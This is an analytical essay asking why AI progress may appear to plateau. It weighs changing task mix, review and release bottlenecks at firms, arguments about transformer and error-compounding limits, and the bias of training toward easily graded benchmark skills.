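There is good evidence that requests get harder. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study by Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Weekly messages per user rose 44%. Low-complexity messages rose 22% and high-complexity messages rose 68%, with most of the growth in complex messages coming in the last six weeks. After better models arrived, developers at first did more of the same kind of work, and moved on to more complex work only after four to six weeks.

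That shift is real but much smaller than the one in the example. If a fifth of the messages had been complex at the start, about 26% would have been complex at the end, counting only the two groups. With 26% hard tasks, the successor in the table would succeed about 89% of the time, and users would notice the improvement. The hard share would have to triple to hide it completely. The shift was still under way when the study ended, so the final effect may be larger.

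If harder requests keep a success rate flat, the delay means that the rate should jump just after a release, while people are still making the same requests as before, and fall back over the following weeks. A success rate that never jumps is harder to explain this way.

Claude Code's users also moved to more ambitious work. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Value rose by about 43% for building sessions and 32% for fixing sessions, so a switch to more valuable kinds of work doesn't fully explain the increase.

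Over the same months, success rates in sessions that produced code rose for both software professionals and everyone else. Under the shifting-mix argument, success rates would stay flat because harder tasks would offset improvements in the models. Instead, the models (or the people using them) improved fast enough to more than offset the harder work. The figures are limited because the price estimates are coarse, a task's value is not the same as its difficulty, and new users kept joining.

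New users can shift the mix the other way, toward simpler tasks. In Anthropic's chat app, the average request became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the March edition of the index. The average wage for the kind of work people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the years of education needed to understand their prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of all conversations as casual users signed up, and programmers were moving their work out of the chat app. A shift like this could raise the average success rate even if the model stayed the same.

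People who had signed up at least six months earlier brought more demanding work than newer users and still succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups on the same narrow kinds of task. The gap may come from practice, or it may come from survivorship, because people who get poor results tend to leave.

The same mixing of users can produce a plateau in usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed at around 45 seconds for months, while the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic attributes the stable median to rapid growth in the number of new users, who give the agent less freedom.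 The long stretches grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the only cause of that growth either.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to holding the mix of tasks fixed. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An average over all tasks would have diluted the gain in success rate. But Anthropic's employees are not typical users, and the tasks they consider challenging may have become harder.

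### Flat results at work

Employers care more about products and profits than about whether a given request succeeded. Those results have often lagged well behind what models can do. People commonly take this as a sign that the models are weaker than their scores suggest, but something else in the organization may be limiting output.

The company that He and colleagues studied offered nearly ideal conditions for AI to succeed. It paid for coding tools without limiting their use, and in June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to double their output within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attributed about a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The rest of the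 doubling came from company-wide changes that they could not assign to any one cause.

Reviewers could not keep up with the pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review made up the difference. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged into the codebase also fell, from 91% to 85%.

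Reviewers had many more changes to judge, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were merged about as often as the others. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. The merge rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether AI made the code worse, since this company was mostly short of reviewers' attention.

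The study doesn't establish that newer models were more useful than older ones, because AI use rose steeply around the time of each release. As a check, the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They also could not measure what the extra code achieved.

The number of merged changes is a common measure of coding output. An earlier study by Sarkar, which Schulz summarized for Cursor, found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished software. They combined public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with data on AI tool use, covering more than 100,000 developers, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

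Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with weak links. Each stage of production combines what comes out of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release, and more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which the two inputs have equal weight, that gives

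output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If both inputs start at 1 and the amount of code rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output could not exceed 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, output has a ceiling whatever the weights. Better models that only write more code would barely raise output further, and a chart of releases would flatten while the models kept improving.

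People review AI code partly because it needs reviewing. As Demirer and colleagues point out, a model whose work needed less checking would ease the bottleneck. The shortage of human attention is therefore partly due to the models. Their marketplace results are similarly ambiguous. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may need time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

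Company profits are an even less direct measure of what the models can do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit. The latter share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of AI-using organizations deploying it widely had risen from 38% to 44%.

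A yes-or-no question can miss growth, since a company where AI's contribution rose from 1% of profit to 4% would give the same answer in both years. But Tinkoff and colleagues also counted respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant, and that group stayed at about 6%, so the question did not miss a general surge. Companies in that group were more likely to have redesigned their workflows around AI. This fits the bottleneck account, though well-run companies may be better both at redesigning workflows and at profiting from AI. The survey doesn't compare models, so it is weak evidence about whether they have plateaued.

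### When a different mix becomes an excuse

The main objection to the task-mix explanation is that it can fit any result. If test scores rise and usefulness doesn't, a defender can say that real work is messier than the test. If usefulness rises and test scores don't, the defender can say that the test has the wrong tasks. If success in use is flat, the defender can say that people are bringing harder work. Someone who picks whichever of these fits will never have to admit that progress has stopped.

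The objection is fair when nobody has measured the mix of tasks, and even careful researchers can lose track of it. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When it later collected new data, it paid participants $50 an hour instead of $150, and METR (2026) believes that this affected who took part and what they worked on. It also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI likely speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, partly because participants said so, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

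Sceptics have a similar problem. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, one suspected that AI would keep mastering every neat test without ever becoming transformative. The sceptic acknowledged that AI agents replacing large numbers of skilled programmers could quickly refute this view, but that only many years without such change could support it.

Researchers can test this explanation by measuring the mix of tasks people bring. They can sort requests by difficulty, using a standard set in advance, and track the success rate within each level. If success on hard requests is no higher than last year, the model has not improved at them, even if people now bring many more. The claim that everyday work is nearly solved fails if people with hard problems see no gains either, and the security founder's experience is evidence against it for the models of early 2025. Researchers can test the effect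 of messiness by comparing the same tools on tidy and untidy work, as He and colleagues partly did with new and old repositories, or by reweighting a test to match real use.

The standard of difficulty has to stay the same over time, which is hard to ensure when a language model sorts the requests. If a newer model takes over as the judge and rates the same requests as easier, a real shift towards harder work could disappear from the data. The data on how requests changed and on how often each kind succeeded also have to come from the same users. Cursor's counts of complex messages and Anthropic's success rates are each informative, but they describe different products with different users, so combining them would mean guessing at the point in dispute.

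## Second explanation: language models are near a true limit

The security start-up's tool may have stopped improving in early 2025 because the models could not get any better at searching a large codebase, or because nobody had trained them to. Sceptics who think the models could not get better often treat several different claims as one. One is that a language model's design rules out certain computations. Another is that small mistakes accumulate over a long task until it fails. A third is that developers will run out of text or money, and a fourth is that the method could in principle produce any ability but would be absurdly expensive. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

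The best-known sceptics rely on more than one argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for over a decade that such systems will never be fully reliable. Stephan's February 2026 interview, *KI-Kritiker Gary Marcus*, reports his view that language models have technical limits they will never cross, however much data developers feed them. By November he was writing mainly about money. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He has based this claim both on compounding errors and on what text leaves out. Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, also counts Judea Pearl, Melanie Mitchell and Ilya Sutskever among the sceptics.

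### Computations that do not fit in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential operations per token, however hard the question is. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer lets every position in the text use information from earlier positions.

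William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if they can widen as the input gets longer and use gates that check whether most of their inputs are on.

Tracking cups in a shell game probably lies outside that class. The task is to give the final order of five numbered cups after a list of swaps. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no circuits of fixed depth can solve this for lists of every length. A network could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million, so a long enough list always needs more rounds than the network has layers. The theorem is about lists of unlimited length, so a model with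 dozens of layers might handle a thousand swaps without contradicting it.

If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a list of 1,000 swaps becomes 1,000 easy steps. The text serves as memory, and the model goes through all its layers again for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of that length.

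Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, makes the same point informally in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He notes that developers explicitly trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to work through problems in this way. These models still have finite memory and can handle only a few hundred thousand tokens at once. But ordinary computers have finite memory too, and that rarely matters in practice.

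The theorem about a single pass still holds, but it does not limit models that reason in writing. It could still matter when a model has to answer immediately, or when a problem needs more written steps than anyone will pay for.

### What text may not teach

Both theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal internal numbers. They don't show that training will find those numbers. LeCun's current argument is about the difference between what a model could compute and what it will learn.

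LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. According to Brown University's (2026) report on his talk there, the system can then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He thinks building such a model requires training on noisy data such as video and audio, which developers of language models tend to neglect. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the company he founded after 12 years at Meta to build such systems. It raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round.

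LeCun's favourite comparison is between a chatbot and a small child. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he says that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day, but that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch.

The arithmetic is plausible. At about four bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens are 120 trillion bytes. By age four, a child who is awake 12 hours a day has been awake for about 63 million seconds, and would need to take in 1.9 million bytes a second to match the model. Estimates of how much data the two optic nerves carry are in that range.

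But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees each second repeats what it saw the second before, while text is a compressed record of what people thought worth writing down. People who are blind from birth receive far less raw sensory data and still develop ordinary human intelligence.

The argument is most convincing for physical skills. Models' trouble with reading analog clocks fits the argument, though neglect of that skill would explain it just as well. The argument is much weaker at explaining why scores on a programming benchmark should flatten, because the code, the problem report and the test results are all text. Frontier models also train on images now, so the dispute is partly about whether predicting tokens is the right way to learn from images.

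### Errors that compound

LeCun's older argument starts from the fact that a model builds each token on the ones it has already written. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the thread in which he set it out. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer off the paths that lead to a correct result. The first token is fine with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and so on, so for an answer of n tokens

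success = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, the model succeeds 0.99^100 = 37% of the time over 100 tokens and 0.004% of the time over 1,000. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but denies that it can eliminate the problem. He still called such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Even if the formula is correct, it sets a true limit only if the error rate e stops falling, and nothing in the formula implies that it will. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the tasks that models can do at the same success rate.

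It also fits ordinary experience badly. An answer of 1,000 English words has about 1,300 tokens, so a model with a 1% error rate per token would write one correctly about twice in a million attempts. Either the error rate is far below 1%, or most errors don't ruin the answer.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, attributes the argument's weakness to its assumptions that errors are independent of one another and that the model can never recover from one. The algebra is correct under those assumptions, but whether real systems meet them is an empirical question, especially when a separate check guides the model.

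To see how much recovery matters, suppose that a model which has gone wrong notices and gets back on track with probability r at each step. If p_n is the probability of being on track after n steps, then

p_(n+1) = (1 − e) × p_n + r × (1 − p_n)

The first part covers a model that was on track and stayed there, and the second a model that had gone wrong and recovered. Starting from p_0 = 1, this gives

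p_n = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

If r is zero, the first term disappears and what remains is LeCun's formula. For any other r, the second term shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, and the success rate settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to nothing. The table uses an error rate of 1% throughout:

| Steps | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per step | 20% chance of recovery per step |
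|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* pointed out that models already recover in this way. While reasoning in writing, a model can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. This shows that r is above zero, but not that it is high on a task lasting days.

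To recover from an error, a model must be able to detect it and undo it. A programming agent can often do both, because it can run the code, see a test fail and restore an earlier version. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) found in 2026 that models often complete very large programming jobs when the results are easy to check. An agent that sends a customer the wrong contract can't take it back, and one that picks a bad research question may not find out for months. Compounding errors are a more serious obstacle in tasks like these, so how much they limit a model depends on the task as much as on the model.

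The formula also casts doubt on some evidence for a deeper failure of reasoning. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus discussed a 2025 study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at long versions of simple puzzles. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told him that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm and left them only to follow it. Mirzadeh concluded that the models' process was not logical.

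One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. With k discs, it takes at least 2^k − 1 moves. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 discs (127 moves), 36% with 10 discs (1,023 moves) and under 2% with 12 discs (4,095 moves). A chart of those results would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, though the model is equally accurate on every move. Knowing the algorithm wouldn't help the model, because its mistakes come from carrying out the steps. This is still a real failure, since a careful person would check the position now and then.

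### Text and money that run out

Developers could also reach a limit because they run short of training data. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that they would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. It revised this estimate in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training data and partly because models can learn from the same text several times. The revised estimate, also reported by Xataka, is that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that developers could use them up between 2026 and 2032.

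LeCun's figure of 30 trillion tokens for a typical model is a tenth of that stock. Developers who want the most from their computing power enlarge the model and the training text together, so the amount of text grows only with the square root of the computing power. Ten times as much text is therefore enough for about 100 times as much computing power. If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of four or five a year, the stock will last about three years.

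Reinforcement learning needs less new text, because the model learns from its own attempts. Carlini gives the example of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training an existing model further. Problems that a machine can mark could run short instead. If text did run out, progress would probably continue in fields that have many such problems and slow down elsewhere.

Money is a more definite constraint. By Carlini's rough figures, the cost of the most expensive training run rose from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later, a thousandfold increase, or about fourfold a year. Two more increases of that size would raise the cost of a run to tens of trillions of dollars by 2034, comparable to the annual output of the United States. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long, and afterwards progress will have to come from cheaper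 chips and better methods.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that the money is already running short. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, and notes that running the models is also expensive, while competition keeps prices down. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. Marcus accepts that models may be improving but doubts they are improving fast enough to justify the investment. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

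Share prices measure what investors expect to earn, and they can fall while models improve. The supply of computing power was still growing quickly in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI estimate that worldwide AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is more than a threefold increase each year. It also lists an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff, who states in the title that AI's gains haven't come from it getting more expensive.

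Still, a loss of funding could produce a plateau that looks like a true limit. Carlini compares it to the American space programme. NASA's funding grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, but its share of the federal budget halved within the next five, a period that included the first moon landing. Nobody has walked on the moon since 1972, although no law of physics prevents it. If AI lost funding in the same way, Carlini notes, we might not learn for a long time what the method could have achieved.

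### Abilities that cost too much

The forum post *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* describes another sense in which scaling could be running out of steam, where each tenfold increase in computing power brings less practical benefit than the one before. On this view, developers may have plenty of money and text, but the method uses them so inefficiently that models can't acquire some abilities.

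*A Bear Case* contains the most developed version of this explanation. Ruthenis pictures a model's competence as separate points in the space of possible problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are problems whose solutions appear in the training data. This would explain why a model can do one task but fail another that is almost identical, even though any person who could do one could do both. More training adds points, so scores keep rising, but the model doesn't become generally smarter at the same rate.

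Ruthenis thinks the important ability language models lack is agency, which means staying on target after a task has become much more complex than the templates the model memorized. Larger models have more templates, so they stay on target longer, but Ruthenis says the returns to adding more diminish steeply. Ruthenis expects reinforcement learning to produce tools that work reliably in particular settings but fail outside them, and to bring only a one-off improvement in fields where results are hard to check.

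Such a method needs far more examples as tasks get longer. If all tasks consist of ten kinds of step in various orders, there are 1,000 different tasks with three steps and a million with six. A template learner, which has to see something close to each task, therefore needs a thousand times as many examples to go from three steps to six, and a thousand times more again to reach nine. A learner that has worked out how to combine the ten steps needs few extra examples or none. The template learner can handle tasks of any length in principle, so no theorem rules it out, but in practice its scores on long tasks would be flat.

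Whether language models learn more like the template learner is an empirical question, and the essay gives two main arguments that they do. One is that people can easily give a model too much credit for its ideas. A user who picks the best of eight suggestions adds only three bits of information, so the result can seem to be the model's work. But if the model can't pick out the good idea itself, it lacks the skill that mattered. Ruthenis notes that this weakness has looked easy to fix since at least GPT-3.5, and thinks it still isn't fixed.

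Ruthenis's other argument concerns AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that let a model set itself tasks and carry them out with little supervision. He argues that if language models had any seed of general agency, even this crude setup would have revealed it, and developers wouldn't have needed ever more elaborate ones. This is less convincing, because a general ability can be useless until it is reliable. By LeCun's formula, an agent that goes wrong on 10% of its steps finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time, compared with 82% for one that goes wrong on 1%. An agent with real but unreliable general skills would therefore also have looked hopeless in 2023.

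Ruthenis wrote that one development might overturn the essay's conclusions, namely mathematics being solved, but did not expect longer reasoning to achieve it. Models have since made a lot of progress toward it. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted by Willison, wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. The solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data, though the methods for finding it may have been. This makes the picture of isolated points harder to defend, at least in mathematics. Ruthenis could reply that mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, and that agency in messier work is a separate matter.

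Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that models have solved some open problems in mathematics, but argue that even impressive success on particular tasks is not the robust and flexible competence that general intelligence originally meant. They may be right about the definition, but their argument is of little use to a forecaster because it doesn't identify a task on which scores should stop rising.

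### A ceiling measured in small models

Direct measurements of a ceiling are rare. Javier Marín's *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports one from experiments in January 2024. Marín tested two families of openly available models, OPT and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The tests included 250 arithmetic problems and 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

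As the models got larger, their accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%, but their accuracy on the MMLU questions stayed between 19% and 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Yet the models' loss on those questions, which measures how little probability they give to the right answer, fell by about 31%. Marín concludes that falling loss can hide a lack of progress, and that going beyond one or two billion parameters barely helped these models on this kind of question.

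The loss figures suggest instead that the models may have been getting steadily closer to the point where accuracy would start to rise. Loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, which means the typical probability given to the right answer rose from about 4.5% (e^−3.1) to 12% (e^−2.1). Accuracy goes up only when the right answer becomes the most likely option, and a model that gives it 12% will usually give another option a higher probability.

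A flat score of 20% could also come from the multiple-choice format. A model of any size that always chose the same letter would score the share of questions with that letter as the answer. Marín infers a systematic bias towards wrong answers but doesn't identify it. With 250 questions, 20% is also less than two standard errors below chance, and testing more models on the same questions doesn't enlarge that sample.

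Marín ran a second experiment that swapped attention patterns, which determine what parts of the text a model draws on, between two OPT models. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, which might mean that the models' knowledge was brittle or only that parts from models of different sizes don't fit together. Before the swap, the two models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU, more than twice their scores in the main experiment. The reported scores are all consistent with a sample of only 16 questions, so they are weak evidence.

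The models Marín tested were small and already old at the time. OPT trained on about 180 billion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, roughly a hundredth of LeCun's figure for a typical model now. Marín acknowledges that current models are considerably more complex, and leaves open whether the ceiling comes from the architecture or from how developers built and trained these two families. The study's measurements don't cover models that look things up or that have had extensive further training. GPT-4, released ten months before the experiments, scored 86% on MMLU overall, which makes it very unlikely that the architecture is responsible.

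### Whether passed limits count against the next one

Carlini objects more generally to claims of a true limit. Physics explains why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers or better hot-air balloons, but no comparable law exists for language models. People have instead named one thing after another that they expected models never to do, and models have since done many of them.

Around 2021, Carlini still thought it obvious that a system trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs and would never build an internal model of the world. Researchers trained a model on chess games by weak players, and it played at a higher level than any game it had seen, although others had thought that a model could never do better than its training data. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance which achievement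 would change their mind.

The long record of failed claims should lower our confidence in the next one without ruling it out. Suppose sceptics are equally likely to have real insight, in which case half of the limits they name are true, or little insight, in which case 5% are. The next limit they name then has a 27.5% chance of being true. If models get past five such limits in a row, it becomes much more likely that the sceptics have little insight, and the chance for the sixth falls to about 7%. That would still matter to anyone planning a large investment.

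The calculation is valid only if somebody chose the five limits before knowing how they would turn out. Models never pass a true limit, so its case stays unresolved year after year. Someone who counts only the settled cases will therefore find that the sceptics were wrong every time, even if many true limits exist. A fair count would take every limit that sceptics named in, say, 2021, including those that models still have not passed.

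The failure of one kind of claim about limits is also little evidence against another kind. If models keep learning things that people thought next-token prediction could never teach, we should doubt the next claim of that sort, but that doesn't tell us whether developers can afford a trillion-dollar training run. Some limits were also real even though engineers got past them. Carlini gives the example of vacuum tubes. Nobody could ever have packed a million of them into a square inch, but computers improved anyway because transistors replaced them. Similarly, the theorem about what a transformer can compute in one pass still holds, and developers got around it by having models reason in writing.

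A forecaster therefore also needs to ask how large a change is needed to get around a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if language models can never become generally intelligent, the next method might not be far off. It dates multi-layer networks to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and step-by-step reasoning to 2024. The gaps between them are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The shrinking is partly an artefact, because recent steps look more important to us than they may in 2050, and step-by-step reasoning was a much smaller change than the transformer. If getting past the next obstacle takes only a change as small as step-by-step reasoning, the plateau could end within a year or two, and many people would still call the result a language model.

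In the 2025 essay, Carlini considers both human-level performance within a few years and a five-year plateau possible. Carlini has no idea what will get in the way of exponential growth, but still expects that something fundamental will, because scaling anything up by many orders of magnitude usually causes unforeseen problems.

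## Third explanation: training improves what is measured and leaves hard skills weak

A model can fail for years at a kind of task it could learn, simply because nobody has trained it on anything similar. According to this explanation, developers raise the scores they track until the skills behind those scores are very strong. The remaining failures come from skills that no score tracks, so the curve flattens.

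Someone made this argument in a 2025 online discussion of why artificial general intelligence might be only a few years away. A forecaster had proposed estimating when models would saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The next steps were to list what still separated those models from real research engineers and estimate how long each gap would take to close.

Another participant objected that progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to progress on the gaps. People soon optimize models for anything they can measure in a standard way, so the gaps are in whatever people can't measure or haven't tried to. Average progress on benchmarks isn't a fair estimate of progress on other skills, because benchmarks don't cover a random sample. People choose skills that are easy to measure, and those skills improve so fast partly because they are easy to measure.

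A forecaster who assumes that unmeasured skills improve as fast as measured ones could be far off. If measured skills gain 10 percentage points a year and unmeasured ones gain 2, the forecaster will expect a 30-point gap in an unmeasured skill to close in three years, but it will take 15.

The participant found it hard to name what was missing, but suggested taste, initiative, and the judgement to see what matters in a messy situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, would easily have beaten the participant in a coding contest, but it couldn't do the participant's job unsupervised for even an hour. People who do that well in contests can usually do the job. The participant also doubted that large gains on GPQA, the science test, had made models much better research assistants, because GPT-4 already knew most of the science.

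These are one user's impressions of models that are now old. METR's time horizons show that later models complete much longer tasks. But METR uses tasks whose results are easy to check, and if the argument is right, we should expect fast progress on those. The point about sampling doesn't depend on any particular model.

### How developers raise a score

The process starts when a developer chooses what to improve. In an interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*, the researcher Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers didn't have to make this choice in pretraining, because they used all the data, but that they have to decide which tasks to include in reinforcement learning. He suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want their next model to look good on, often without meaning to.

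In the discussion *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a Google DeepMind employee similarly wrote, "We do hill climb on notable benchmarks". The employee was sure that the company did not deliberately train on test answers, but thought some overfitting was likely, meaning that a score rises more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

Next, the developer makes or buys training tasks. Barber and Denain describe this business for Epoch AI, based on information from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. Each task has an instruction and a grader, and the model works on it inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. The instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported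 that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites, often for about $20,000 each.

Then the model attempts each task many times. In a common method, the training procedure compares each attempt's score with the average for that task and reinforces the attempts that score above it. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the task.

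For this reason, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a model to succeed on a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64). With a 0.1% success rate, the chance is 6%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on skills the model already has to some degree. A developer who trains a model on tasks it almost never completes may see no improvement at first, even if the model could learn the skill from easier tasks.

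Once the score has risen, the developer moves on. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the model succeeds about 70% of the time and replacing it with a harder one. Developers also move on from whole fields. They started with mathematics and programming, and the next big area was office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. The founder of one company that builds training environments expected rapid growth in office work because AI developers favour work that is valuable and "quantifiable".

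Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, describes the same cycle in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He says that whoever builds a new evaluation has also built a way to produce training data, so developers soon optimize for the evaluation and it becomes obsolete. This happens even if they never target that test, because they train on similar data.

Developers may have good reasons to leave a skill alone. Another participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that an AI company short of engineering time might gain most from models that write experiment code quickly under supervision. It could reasonably postpone teaching them research taste until its researchers were working faster. Dubois says that few people have the expertise to improve a model in a given field, so OpenAI has to choose which fields come first. The company is unlikely to start with a skill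 that nobody knows how to grade.

### Skills that are expensive to grade

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It lists five conditions that make verification easy. The table applies them to two kinds of work:

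| Condition | Fixing a bug | Choosing a research idea |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Mostly, if the program now works | Experts often disagree |
| Checking is fast | Automatic tests take seconds or minutes | Results may take months |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Thousands of copies of the tests can run together | Each idea needs its own experiments |
| The check closely tracks quality | Usually, though tests miss some faults | A good idea can fail because of a mistake or bad luck |
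| Solutions can be ranked | By the share of tests they pass | Only roughly |

The essay's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. This is good evidence that AI masters work that is easy to check, but weaker evidence that it does badly at other work. A benchmark that was hard to score would probably never have become popular, so there are few results for work that is hard to check.

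Suppose a human expert needs half an hour to grade an answer and charges $100 an hour. Grading one model's answers to 500 questions would then cost $25,000. Training the model on 10,000 tasks with 64 attempts each would require 640,000 judgements, which would cost $32 million, or $3,200 per task. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite an estimate of roughly $2,400 per task for computing.

Human grading would therefore more than double the cost of training, which is expensive but possible. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. For many skills, time is a bigger problem than money. A developer can't run thousands of rounds of training if each round must wait a month to learn whether a research idea was any good.

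Developers test and train a skill less when it is expensive to grade. A weakness in that skill can then persist without appearing on any chart, and if someone finds a way to fix it, no score rises to show the improvement. Skills missing from benchmarks are therefore likely to be weaker than the ones included.

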